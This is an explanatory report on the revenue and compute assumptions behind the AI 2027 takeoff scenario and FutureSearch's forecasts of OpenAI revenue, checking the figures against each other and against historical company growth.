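# Revenue and reinvestment assumptions in AI takeoff scenarios

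## How takeoff scenarios link a lab's sales to its lead

A takeoff scenario is a dated story of how AI goes from present systems to superhuman ones. Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI systems pass human ability and keep improving. Some writers offer the story as a forecast, and others as a stress test, a possible course of events that a government or company ought to be ready for. Readers need to know which kind a scenario is before checking its figures, which have to be likely in a forecast but only possible in a stress test.

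A prominent example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander reworked the prose. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (group simulations of how advanced AI might arrive) and on comments from more than 100 people. Their stated aim was predictive accuracy. Claims about the future are usually vague, but concrete ones can be checked later.

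Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that he hoped many other people would write scenarios. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a good alternative scenario and names *AI and Leviathan* and *A History of The Future* among earlier ones that would qualify. Policy institutes also write scenarios. The European think tank CFG combines expert groups with foresight methods, arguing that AI changes too fast for historical analogies to be much use.

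*AI 2027* is a forecast that Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. He explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, but that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and other members of the team had later medians. The story centers on OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American lab leads, with the others three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up its own AI research, which costs a great deal of money, so the story needs an account of where that money comes from.

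### The loop from sales to compute

OpenAI's chief financial officer describes the same mechanism in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). Friar writes that compute (the computing power for training and running AI models) leads to better research, which leads to better products, which bring wider use and the revenue to fund the next round of compute. Each of these steps depends on conditions that may not hold.

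The first link is OpenBrain's sale of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work with little supervision, whereas a chatbot answers questions. *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027*, by FutureSearch, a forecasting group that also contributed to *AI 2027*, concludes that a lab could reach sales of $100 billion a year by mid-2027 only through a huge new business in agents. Its stated critical assumption is that AI keeps improving at recent rates, so that agents do complex office work reliably. It also assumes that a lab can charge a significant fraction of the salary of the worker the agent replaces. That seems plausible while only one or two labs have an agent good enough for the job. If five have one, competition pulls the price towards the cost of running the agent, and the customer keeps most of the saving. Prices for existing models can fall fast. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*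 (2026) reports an 80% price cut on one model in a single day and presents it as a way to make more kinds of work worth doing. Whether such a cut raises or lowers total revenue depends on how much more customers then buy.

Sales bring a lab cash and help it raise money from investors. The lab can reinvest only the cash left after it pays to serve its customers. If it takes in $10 billion and spends $6 billion running the agents it sold, it has at most $4 billion left, before salaries. Investors can supply much more, but that depends on whether they still expect fast growth to lead to profit. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, a news report of October 2026, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, even though its quarterly revenue had grown more than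 tenfold in a year. The report links a wider sell-off in technology shares to doubts about spending on data centres with borrowed money.

Next, the lab spends the money on chips, assuming there are chips to buy. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the supplement to *AI 2027* on computing power, expects advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and production of the fast memory itself to limit growth in chip output to about 1.65 times a year. When buyers' budgets grow faster than that, some of the extra money goes into higher prices. A lab must also book capacity years before it knows what its customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains, citing a tally of up to $807 billion in agreements by Anthropic over the coming decade. So the chips a lab uses in 2027 depend largely on the 2027 sales that it and its suppliers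 expected in 2025 or 2026.

The lab then uses some of the chips for research. This assumes that it will hold them back from paying customers and that more compute for researchers produces better AI at a worthwhile rate. *AI 2027* expresses the gain from AI help as a research progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only improvements in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into performance. *AI 2027* estimates that these improvements account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding more compute, which AI help does not directly speed up.

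For a lab's revenue and its lead to reinforce each other, better models have to bring in more revenue, so the lab has to sell them. In AI 2027, OpenBrain often doesn't sell its best models. It keeps its new model, Agent-2, to itself in January 2027, and in July it releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than the Agent-3 it uses internally and ten times cheaper. Its revenue therefore comes from a weaker version of its best model, and the scenario depends on that version being well ahead of anything a rival sells.

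There is also a shorter loop, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems without involving customers. This loop drives OpenBrain's progress during 2027, and sales matter to it mainly because they help pay for the chips. The two loops are easy to confuse because people in the industry use the same word for both. When thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop" as the core business plan in Anthropic's share prospectus, he means the self-improvement loop.

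The evidence for the longer loop is ambiguous. Friar reports that OpenAI's compute grew 9.5 times between 2023 and 2025 and its revenue about 10 times, and she takes this to mean that more compute would have brought more sales. But the figures would fit equally well if rising sales had let the company rent more compute, or if investors had paid for growth in both. Dean says his revenue and cost projections depend far more on the scenario's rapid AI progress than his chip production figures do, so the revenue projections aren't independent evidence for that progress.

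### Revenue and compute: the basic terms

"Revenue" can mean either booked revenue or a run rate. Booked revenue is what a company records in sales over a set period, such as a calendar year. A run rate takes recent sales, usually one month's, and scales them up to a year. Suppose a lab sells $100 million of agents in January and 20% more each month after that. By December it sells about $743 million a month. Its booked revenue for the year is just under $4.0 billion, while its December run rate is $8.9 billion, more than twice as much. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the lab's sales grew during the year.

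The gap between run rate and calendar-year revenue is large in real accounts too. For 2024, FutureSearch puts OpenAI's revenue at $3.7 billion, while Friar gives $6 billion of "ARR" (annual recurring revenue, here in effect a run rate). Definitions also vary between companies. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, notes that a run rate usually annualises recent revenue but sometimes recent bookings (orders that customers have placed). An investor told Fortune (2026) that he would first look up the definition of revenue in Anthropic's prospectus. Someone who compares a company's run rate with a scenario's calendar-year revenue can easily conclude that the world is a year ahead of the scenario when it is on schedule.

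Compute needs a common unit because labs report it in chips, dollars or gigawatts of electric power. Dean uses the H100-equivalent, which is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2024. He projects that Nvidia's Rubin chip will do six times as many operations per second as an H100, so 100,000 Rubins would count as 600,000 H100-equivalents. Counting chips would miss this difference. Counting gigawatts would also miss changes in performance, because Dean estimates that one gigawatt runs about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and about 1.8 million in 2027.

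The unit suits training better than serving customers. How fast a chip produces text depends mainly on how quickly it can read from memory, and Dean switches to a measure of memory bandwidth when he estimates how many AI researchers OpenBrain can run. The specialised chip he imagines for 2027 equals 100 H100s in the original unit and 200 by memory bandwidth.

A lab can rent compute instead of owning it. Dean lists owners and end-users separately. Microsoft owns data centres and rents capacity to OpenAI, and Amazon does the same for Anthropic. The renter pays for a year's use, and the owner funds the buildings and chips. So in the scenario's figures for 2026, OpenBrain can spend $40 billion a year to use hardware that costs $200 billion to own. Friar describes OpenAI's policy as "partnering rather than owning". In Dean's projection, the leading company starts building its own data centres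 only in late 2026, once its run rate reaches about $50 billion.

Renting computing power makes a lab's money go further at first, but it also leaves the lab dependent on suppliers that may have other interests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* points out that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. The investor in Fortune wanted to know whether the company's leases were short or long, and that seems the right question about OpenBrain too.

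A lab divides its compute between external deployment and internal use. External deployment means running models for paying customers and other outside users. Internal use is everything else: training new models, generating synthetic data (text and worked problems that AI systems write for other AI systems to learn from), running experiments, and running the AI systems that do the lab's research. External deployment earns money, but it uses chips that could otherwise be doing research. In Dean's projection, the external share of the leader's compute falls from a third in 2024 to about an eighth at the end of 2027. His subtotal for internal work leaves out training, so his percentages need to be added up again before they are compared with another source's.

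### Growing with the industry and growing past rivals

"Revenue pays for compute" can mean that AI sales let the whole industry expand, or that they let one company expand faster than the others. Readers often accept the second claim because of evidence for the first.

Strong sales don't increase a lab's relative lead in compute if its rival grows at the same rate. Suppose one hypothetical lab has 100,000 H100-equivalents and another has 80,000. If agents sell well and both labs triple their revenue and compute, the larger lab still has 1.25 times as much compute as the smaller.

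Dean forecasts that the leader's compute will grow about 40-fold between March 2025 and December 2027. A factor of about 10 comes from growth in the world's stock of AI chips, and a factor of about 4 from the leader's larger share of that stock. Strong demand for AI in general could explain the tenfold growth, whichever company led. The leader's larger share needs a separate explanation, because when chip supply is limited, a lab can raise its share only by outbidding other users. Whether it can do so depends on how much it can pay compared with them. Some of them, such as Google and Meta, don't depend on selling agents because they can pay for chips with advertising revenue.

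A lab's share of the world's chips can grow much more than its lead over its nearest competitor. In the version of Dean's projection where OpenAI leads, OpenAI's share rises from 5% to 20%, while the share used for Google's AI development rises from 6% to 16% and xAI's from 2% to 12%. The labs get much of this added share by crowding out ordinary users of computing power in the United States and elsewhere. OpenAI ends up with 1.25 times Google's compute for AI development, which is a real lead but far smaller than "40-fold" suggests.

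In a takeoff scenario, revenue growth across the industry affects when AI reaches a given level, while a lab's growth relative to its rivals affects which lab gets there first and by how many months. If agents sell badly for every lab, the scenario's events may happen later with the labs in the same order. A price war could shrink the leader's advantage even in a year of record sales.

### Questions for an assessor

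Six questions cover the ground. The order matters, since most of the answers depend on the one before.

1. Where does the revenue figure come from? The writers may have extended a trend, built the figure up from customers and prices, or picked a number that the plot required. Check whether it is booked revenue or a run rate, and for what date. Even copying it down takes care: for OpenBrain's revenue in 2026, the main text of *AI 2027* has $35 billion and Dean's supplement $45 billion.
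2. Who buys, and at what price? A total in the tens of billions has to break down into some number of customers who each pay some amount a month. Ask whether that many buyers exist, and whether they would still pay the price if a second lab offered a similar agent.
3. Who pays for the chips? Customers, investors, lenders and cloud companies can all do it, on different terms and with different reasons to stop.
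4. How does the lab divide its compute? Chips that it keeps for research earn nothing this year, so a scenario with high sales and a great deal of research needs enough chips for both.
5. What can rivals do? They can raise money of their own, buy from the same suppliers, cut prices or copy methods. In *AI 2027* the trailing companies ask the government to slow OpenBrain down, and fail because it already has the President's support.
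6. What has happened since? Compare like with like, run rate with run rate and the same month with the same month. Then check the links between the figures as well as the figures, because a real company can hit the revenue in a scenario without gaining the lead that the revenue was supposed to pay for.

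## Taking the revenue and compute figures out of AI 2027

The figures for OpenBrain are in two documents. The scenario describes the products and includes a panel of statistics for each period, while the compute supplement gives the yearly revenue and the chip arithmetic. Copying the figures out separately is useful because Dean did not derive his revenue figures from the products in the story, so each document provides a rough check on the other.

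### What OpenBrain sells and what it keeps

In AI 2027's account of mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents bungle tasks and few people use them. The better ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. AI 2027 illustrates that price with two real products from early 2025, OpenAI's Pro plan at $200 a month and the coding agent Devin at $500.

OpenBrain's public model at the end of that year is Agent-0. By early 2026 several competing models have matched it, including an open-weights model that anybody can download and run. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which it already uses for its own research. Late in 2026, when others seem to be catching up again, it releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier to adapt to particular jobs. The next product, Agent-3-mini, doesn't come out until July 2027, when OpenBrain releases it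 in response to American rivals whose models are close to the automated coder it had in January.

All three releases come just after competitors have closed the gap. Between releases, OpenBrain keeps its newer models to itself. It cites Agent-2's dangers as a reason for holding that model back (the AI Futures Project puts "responsibly" in quotation marks), but it also wants the model for research, and further training is still improving it a good deal. Agent-3 stays in-house too. Agent-3-mini is smaller partly so that serving customers doesn't delay internal work.

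The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. In December it gives leading politicians and military officers expensive, restricted access to Agent-5, and a wider group in government, business and the media can choose from products that Agent-5 has designed.

| Period | New to customers | Kept inside |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-0, already public | Agent-1 |
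| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Newer versions of Agent-1 |
| Late 2026 | Agent-1-mini | Agent-2, in training |
| January to June 2027 | Nothing | Agent-2, then Agent-3 from March |
| July 2027 | Agent-3-mini | Agent-3 |
| September and October 2027 | Nothing | Agent-4 |
| November and December 2027 (race ending) | Restricted access to Agent-5, and products it designed | Agent-5 until December |

The AI Futures Project expects a real company to release models more often than every eight months, but left the smaller releases out of AI 2027 for brevity.

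AI 2027 has very little about who pays for AI. Before the story splits, it gives no dollar price or subscriber count for any OpenBrain product. The only named customer is the US Department of Defense, which begins contracting for cyber work, data analysis and research in 2026 but moves slowly because of its procurement process. Agent-3-mini sets off a boom in apps and business software. By October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. This figure is the closest the story comes to a market size, and it covers every AI company.

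AI 2027 gives a little more detail on income. According to a margin note, AI companies' revenues triple over 2025 and OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion. The panel for 2026 lists OpenBrain's revenue as $35 billion, but the story alone doesn't include enough information to derive that figure.

### The yearly revenue and compute costs

Dean's financial table runs from 2023 to 2027. He bases the first two years on OpenAI and projects the rest for whichever company leads. If that company is Google or Meta, the figures cover only its AI business, treated as a separate firm.

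| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1B | $4B | $14B | $45B | $140B |
| Growth on the year before | – | 4.0x | 3.5x | 3.2x | 3.1x |
| Compute cost | $1.8B | $6B | $16B | $40B | $100B |
| Growth on the year before | – | 3.3x | 2.7x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| Revenue minus compute cost | –$0.8B | –$2B | –$2B | +$5B | +$40B |

(The last row is a subtraction added here.)

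The revenue line extrapolates from two data points, OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024. Dean expects growth to slow gradually but stay exponential through 2027, because agents will attract subscribers who pay a lot for products such as a "drop-in remote worker".

Two data points give only one growth rate, so how fast that rate falls is a judgement, and the 2027 figure is very sensitive to it. If revenue had kept growing fourfold each year, it would reach $256 billion in 2027. If growth had dropped to 3 times, then 2.5, then 2, it would reach $60 billion. Both paths fit OpenAI's two figures as well as the path to $140 billion does. Rounding also makes a difference, since starting from FutureSearch's $3.7 billion for 2024 and keeping the later growth rates lowers the 2027 figure to about $130 billion.

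Dean derives the compute line differently, starting from a New York Times report that OpenAI expected to spend $5.4 billion on computing in 2024. He forecasts that the leader's compute use will grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year. After he adjusts for the falling price per unit of chip performance, spending grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

In the table, revenue overtakes compute cost in 2026. This doesn't show that OpenBrain is profitable, since compute is the only cost listed. The table omits salaries and the money OpenBrain pays people to record themselves doing long tasks as training data for its models, which the AI Futures Project puts at about $4 billion a year.

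The revenue figures are also a little hard to reconcile with the release dates. Dean elsewhere puts the leader's run rate at $50 billion at the end of 2026. If sales stayed at that rate until Agent-3-mini came out in July, OpenBrain would take in $25 billion in the first half of 2027 and would need $115 billion in the second half, an average run rate of $230 billion. That is an extreme case, because customers would keep finding uses for Agent-1-mini and some of those smaller releases would come out. Still, a good part of the $140 billion seems to depend on how one product sells in its first six months.

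### Where the leader's compute comes from

The forecast of the leader's compute has two parts, the world's stock of AI chips and the leader's share of it.

To project the stock of compute, Dean multiplies two yearly growth factors. The first is 1.35 for chip efficiency, a historical trend from the research group Epoch AI, and the second is 1.65 for chip production, the growth that packaging and memory allow. The product is 2.23, and he uses 2.25. At that rate, the world's stock grows from 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 100 million at the end of 2027.

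For the share, he estimates that OpenAI was using 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, around 5% of the total, and that the leader will be using 15% to 20% three years later. That is growth of roughly 1.5 times a year. Putting the two together:

2.25 × 1.5 = 3.375, or about 3.4 times a year

Over three years this compounds to a factor of 38, which turns 460,000 H100-equivalents into nearly 18 million.

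Revenue does not enter this calculation. Changing the $140 billion in the financial table to $70 billion would not affect any of the chip figures, or the cost of the chips, which follows from the amount of compute. So the supplement contains no formula in which OpenBrain earns money, buys chips with it and grows.

Revenue makes the compute forecast more believable in two ways. First, it gives companies a reason to build data centres. Dean expects construction to continue because AI developers will start to earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and he lowers Meta's projected share of the world's chips because its mostly open models bring in less. Second, revenue is a check on whether the leader can afford its compute. Dean describes the leader's decision to build its own data centres as consistent with the $50 billion run rate. He also forecasts that the compute serving customers will grow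 from 75,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 2 million in 2027, and notes that this is roughly in proportion to revenue. That description is fair, since the compute grows about 27-fold and the revenue 35-fold.

The loop from sales to compute appears in a footnote, where Dean explains that he models a single leading company because he expects a lead to compound, both through revenue that buys more compute and through automated research. He calls this a point of relatively high uncertainty and adds that his "leading AI company" could be viewed as the top one to three companies. If three companies can fill the role, growth of 3.4 times a year is not evidence that one of them pulls away from the other two.

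A reader who doubts the revenue forecast therefore has to adjust the compute forecast separately, by changing the leading company's share of the world's chips. If weak sales left that company with 5%, it would have about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 15 to 20 million. The forecast for the world's total stock depends less on one company's sales, but it assumes $1 trillion of spending on AI data centres in 2027, which would be in doubt if sales were poor across the industry.

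### How sure the authors are

The supplement labels each of its parts by how much confidence it deserves. In his summary, Dean separately sorts them by how much they depend on the scenario's rapid AI progress.

| Part | Label | Dependence on the scenario's AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Uncertain but informed | Relatively independent |
| Who owns and uses the chips | Uncertain but informed, from limited public information | Relatively independent |
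| How the leader divides its compute | Exploratory, a best guess | Far more dependent |
| AI systems that do research | Uncertain but informed | Far more dependent |
| Training runs, costs, revenue and power | Uncertain but informed | Far more dependent |

The revenue forecast is in the bottom row. Its "informed" label is easy to misread, because it has to mean informed on the assumption that AI improves as fast as it does in the story. Read that way, the $140 billion is an estimate of what a leading lab could earn in 2027 if it had Agent-3-mini to sell, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a forecast of AI revenue in general.

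A label can also overstate how certain a figure is. The number of AI researchers that OpenBrain can run is labelled "informed", but it is calculated from the 6% of compute that OpenBrain gives them, which comes from the part labelled a best guess. The revenue line doesn't have this problem because it isn't calculated from the division of compute.

The top two rows also depend slightly on the story. Dean estimates that the average chip made in 2027 will be 2.4 times as efficient as an H100, rather than the 2.2 times implied by the trend alone, because he expects AI to help design specialised chips. Without that help, the world would make about 55 million H100-equivalents in 2027 instead of 60 million.

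In the scenario, the AI Futures Project says it considers its forecast substantially more grounded through the end of 2026 than afterward, because it mostly extended existing trends for 2025 and 2026. It considers it plausible that AI will improve up to about five times slower or faster in 2027 than in the story. The largest revenue figure is for 2027 and is given without a range.

### Figures that disagree

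Most inconsistencies show up when you compare figures for a quantity that appears in more than one place, or calculate a quantity from related figures and compare the result with the published one. Mismatches are to be expected in a document with this many numbers, and they matter only if they change a conclusion.

AI 2027's tables give different figures for compute spending in 2027. The financial table gives $100 billion, while the table that divides the leader's compute by use gives quarterly figures of $20 billion, $25 billion, $30 billion and $45 billion, or $120 billion for the year. For 2024 to 2026, the usage table has the lower figures, at $5.4 billion, $12.5 billion and $30 billion. Over all four years, the usage table totals $168 billion and the financial table totals $162 billion, so most of the disagreement is about timing.

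Dividing spending by the number of chips helps to choose between the two tables' spending figures. In the usage table, a year's use of one H100-equivalent costs about $7,500 in 2026 and $11,200 in 2027. Using the financial table's spending, the cost falls from $10,000 to about $9,300. Dean expects buyers to compete harder for chips in 2027 but still expects performance per dollar to improve, so the price should fall. The financial table's $100 billion for 2027 therefore looks like the better figure. Using $120 billion instead would halve that year's gap between revenue and compute cost, from $40 billion to $20 billion.

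Dean gives the growth of the leader's share of compute as 1.5 times a year in one place and 1.4 in another, but the difference hardly matters. Over three years, the leader's compute grows 38-fold with the higher figure and 31-fold with the lower, and both results are well within the uncertainty of the forecast. His list of training runs favours 1.5, since it shows the share rising from 6% around the start of 2025 to 18% in the autumn of 2027. He also gives the yearly improvement in performance per dollar as both 1.4 and 1.5 times. Dividing the 3.4-fold yearly growth in compute by 1.5 gives growth in spending of 2.3 times a year, while dividing it by 1.4 gives the 2.4 in his text.

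Dean mistakenly writes that OpenAI's compute spending rose 11 to 22 times a year from 2022 to 2024. His inputs are $250 million to $500 million in 2022 and $5.4 billion in 2024, so spending rose 11 to 22 times over the full two years, or about 3.3 to 4.6 times a year. His later figures don't use the mistaken rate.

A mismatch in chip counts affects the story more. A footnote to September 2027 gives OpenBrain 100 million H100-equivalents. In Dean's forecast, the whole world has that many at the end of the year, and OpenBrain has 12 to 15 million. The footnote's estimate, based on 100 million, is that a large part of the company's chips could train Agent-4 in about three weeks. With 15 million and the same assumptions, training would take about eleven weeks on all of the company's chips, and the story's next milestone is only two months away.

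The scenario puts OpenBrain's 2026 revenue at $35 billion, while the supplement puts it at $45 billion. This is the discrepancy that matters for judging revenue. Both documents put compute costs that year at $40 billion, so OpenBrain's revenue either falls $5 billion short of its compute costs or exceeds them by $5 billion.

The run rates fit revenue of $35 billion in 2026 better than $45 billion. A company whose sales grow steadily at 3.2 times a year ends the year with a run rate about 1.7 times its booked revenue. Revenue of $45 billion would therefore mean a run rate of about $76 billion in December 2026, and $35 billion would mean about $59 billion. Dean's own figure for the end of 2026 is $50 billion. He also supports his table with FutureSearch's estimate of a $100 billion run rate in mid-2027, but revenue of $140 billion in 2027 would require a run rate of about $133 billion by then.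 His yearly revenue figures are thus on the high side of the project's numbers, and a real company could fall 25% below them and still be on track with the scenario.

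## Rebuilding the $100 billion forecast from customers and prices

Dean supports his revenue table with work by FutureSearch, which argued in April 2025 that a leading lab could reach a run rate of $100 billion by mid-2027. To support this claim, FutureSearch compared OpenAI with the companies that had grown fastest from $1 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue. It also added up the revenue from OpenAI's product lines, multiplying each line's subscribers by its monthly price.

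Both arguments started from the $100 billion figure, which came from the scenario. *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) describes FutureSearch's task as laying out the most likely way a lab could reach that figure. The work therefore tested whether $100 billion was possible. A month later, FutureSearch considered how likely it was, and its answer was much lower.

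### How fast other companies reached $100 billion

The company dates are in FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), the forecast it published that May.

| Company | Reached $1B | Reached $100B | Years, as FutureSearch counts them | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1990 | 2018 | 28 | 1.18x |
| Amazon | 1997 | 2015 | 18 | 1.29x |
| Google | 2003 | 2017 | 14 | 1.39x |
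| Facebook | 2009 | 2021 | 11 | 1.52x |
| ByteDance | 2017 | 2023 | 6 | 2.15x |
| OpenAI (projected) | 2023 | 2027 | 4 | 3.16x |

(The last column is a calculation added here. Facebook's dates are 12 years apart, which would make its growth about 1.47x.)

FutureSearch concludes that the time companies take to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue has fallen by roughly 40% per decade, and that four years for OpenAI, which would put it there by mid-2027, would continue the trend. A trend line through the five completed cases predicts a somewhat longer time of 4.6 to 4.8 years for a company that reached $1 billion in 2023, depending on how you count Facebook. That puts the $100 billion run rate in early 2028. The prediction also depends heavily on ByteDance, and without it rises to 5.4 to 6 years.

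A bigger problem is that the five companies were chosen because they reached $100 billion at or near record speed. The list leaves out companies that reached $1 billion just as fast and then stalled. Record times can only get shorter, so a line through successive records slopes downward whatever happens to ordinary fast-growing companies. Such a line can show that four years isn't absurd, but not how likely a company that has just reached $1 billion is to set the next record.

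Estimating those odds requires counting the failures as well. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* comes closer because it starts from four companies whose revenue grew unusually fast to $10 billion. Only Google went on to $100 billion, and the other three have yet to pass $40 billion. Four companies is also a tiny sample, but it includes some that fell short. Epoch AI also found seven US companies in the past fifty years that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in under a decade, but none did it in as little as three years. Dean's revenue line rises by the same factor, from $14 billion to $140 billion, in two years. In OpenAI's favor, its revenue was roughly tripling each year around the $10 billion mark, while Google's had only been doubling.

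A cruder method gives the same figure. FutureSearch's *Appendix* (2025) fits steady growth of 9.4% a month, or 194% a year, to OpenAI's reported revenue. Its purpose was to estimate the current run rate, and its table stops at December 2025. If growth continues at the same pace, the run rate is $86 billion in June 2027 and passes $100 billion in August. The forecast therefore implies that OpenAI's 2024 growth rate hardly slows for another two and a half years. That seems easier to judge than a trend through record-holders, and it shows how much the forecast depends on a new product to sustain growth.

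### The product lines

FutureSearch finds that new product in agents.

| Product line | Run rate, early 2025 | Run rate, June 2027 | Growth | Share of listed 2027 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $3.8B | $14.5B | 3.8x | 15% |
| Enterprise subscriptions | $2.3B | $17.4B | 7.6x | 18% |
| Agents | $0.5B | $62.6B | 125x | 66% |
| Total | $6.6B | $94.5B | 14.3x | |

(The shares are added here.)

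The 2027 total in FutureSearch's text is $99 billion, $4.5 billion more than the lines add up to. The difference is probably revenue from the API, which developers pay for to use OpenAI's models in their own software. FutureSearch estimates that the API was bringing in about $0.5 billion a year in mid-2024 and doubts that it will drive growth, because customers can switch easily and prices keep falling.

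Dividing the revenue in each line by a price gives the number of customers needed. The ordinary ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, so the 15.5 million paying consumers in January 2025 brought in $3.7 billion a year, which matches the table. Reaching $14.5 billion would take 60 million subscribers. The median in FutureSearch's May forecast is 62 million, which would mean faster growth than Amazon Prime, Netflix or Apple Music had at a similar size. For enterprise subscriptions, FutureSearch counts just over 2 million users in February 2025, with revenue of about $96 a month per user. At that rate, $17.4 billion would take 15 million users.

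FutureSearch names five types of ag ​​ent: assistants, customer service representatives, knowledge workers (such as analysts and consultants), software engineers and R&D researchers. Assistants need a person to oversee them, and FutureSearch treats the other four as replacement workers. Only assistants had a market price in early 2025, the $200 a month charged for ChatGPT Pro. The higher prices come from reports that OpenAI planned to charge up to $2,000 a month for low-end agents, $10,000 for one that develops software and $20,000 for one that does "PhD-level research". The next table shows the whole $62.6 billion divided by each price. The figures for US workers are from FutureSearch's appendix.

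| Price a month | Price a year | Agents needed for $62.6B | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2,400 | 26 million | 125,000 ChatGPT Pro subscribers in early 2025 |
| $2,000 | $24,000 | 2.6 million | 2.95 million US customer service staff, paid $40,000 on average |
| $10,000 | $120,000 | 520,000 | 1.66 million US software engineers, paid $138,000 |
| $20,000 | $240,000 | 260,000 | 1.51 million US researchers, paid $115,000 |

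Assistants can't bring in this revenue alone, since 26 million people would have to pay $200 a month. Suppose instead that OpenAI sells a mix of products at the same monthly prices. Each year, 5 million assistants at $200 would bring in $12 billion, 1 million customer service and knowledge-work agents at $2,000 would bring in $24 billion, 200,000 software engineers at $10,000 would bring in another $24 billion, and 10,000 researchers at $20,000 would bring in $2.4 billion. More than three quarters of the $62.4 billion total would come from the customer service, knowledge-work and software engineering agents, which do a job without supervision. Even the assistants would need 40 times as many subscribers as ChatGPT Pro had in early 2025.

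The prices are also high relative to wages. An agent at $2,000 a month costs 60% of a customer service salary, and one at $10,000 costs 87% of a software engineer's. A research agent at $20,000 would have to do the work of more than two average researchers before the customer saved anything on salaries. It might well do that, since software can work around the clock, but such a high price doesn't fit FutureSearch's argument that agents can cost a fraction of a salary and still save customers a lot.

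FutureSearch puts the US wage bill at $118 billion for customer service, $229 billion for software engineering and $173 billion for research, a total of $520 billion. The forecast's $62.6 billion in agent revenue is 12% of that. If agents cost half as much as the people whose work they do, that revenue would pay for the work of nearly a quarter of the staff in these three occupations. One company's agents would be doing all of that work about two years after the category barely existed. Sales abroad and in other occupations would lower the share. The market is therefore big enough, but it is uncertain whether sales can grow that fast.

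### Halving the price or the number of customers

The total depends far more on agent revenue than on any other line. If agents sell at half the price, or to half as many customers, their revenue falls from $62.6 billion to $31.3 billion and the total falls from $99 billion to about $68 billion. If both happen, the total falls to $52 billion. By comparison, halving consumer subscriptions would leave a total of $92 billion, and halving enterprise subscriptions would leave $90 billion. To make up for halved agent revenue, ChatGPT would need about 190 million paying consumers instead of 60 million.

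Halving the number of customers and halving the price reduce revenue equally, but they leave different amounts to reinvest. Randaly (2025), in *Comments on “AI 2027”*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, gives OpenAI's 2024 revenue as $4 billion and its spending on running models for users as $2 billion. At that ratio, serving all the agent customers in the forecast would cost $31.3 billion. Halving the number of customers would also halve that cost and leave about $16 billion, while halving the price would leave the cost unchanged and nothing to reinvest. FutureSearch gives a much higher gross margin, 75%, for OpenAI's API in June 2024. At that margin, halving the number of customers would leave $23 billion and halving the price would leave $16 billion.

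A price war is therefore worse for a scenario in which sales pay for research. It is also the more likely of the two if several labs have good agents.

### What FutureSearch itself expected

In May 2025, FutureSearch forecast a median run rate for OpenAI of $39 billion in mid-2027, with an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. A run rate of $100 billion is far above that interval, so the forecasters gave OpenAI less than a one-in-ten chance of reaching it. Halving the agent revenue lowers the run rate to $68 billion, which is still about equal to their 90th percentile.

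Agents account for $59 billion of the $60 billion gap between the $39 billion and $99 billion totals, because differences in the other revenue lines roughly cancel out. In the median case, agents bring in $3.7 billion. Most of that comes from assistants, with 1.1 million subscribers at $200 a month paying $2.6 billion a year, and the rest comes from early customer service and knowledge-work agents. The median case includes no sales of AI software engineers or researchers. The $100 billion forecast therefore depends on selling agents that replace workers, and more optimism about ChatGPT subscriptions would hardly help justify it.

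At the low end, the forecasters imagined Microsoft competing directly with OpenAI, more researchers leaving, and a shortage of data centers, with revenue peaking in 2026.

Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, was blunter in *OpenAI’s $125B Claim*, an interview with the technology newsletter Gradient Flow. He called OpenAI's projection at the time, $125 billion of revenue in 2029, plausible in theory but "highly implausible in practice". He doubted that tens of millions of people would keep paying $20 a month when Google and Meta offered good assistants free. He expected competition to keep driving down API prices, and his own company had already moved its spending from OpenAI to rivals. He thought agents were the only credible route to very large revenue, and that they would bring in at least a third of OpenAI's revenue if it reached $60 billion to $90 billion in 2027.

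Schwarz and his colleagues also had doubts about the AI 2027 scenario. They expect its developments to come much later than the AI Futures Project does, even if they happen as described. Real experiments can take weeks or months, which delays research however many AI researchers a lab has. A longer wait gives the US government more time to intervene. The scenario also depends on at least one lab giving most of its resources to AI for internal use, but OpenAI, the most likely candidate, had been talking more about consumer revenue than about transformative AI.

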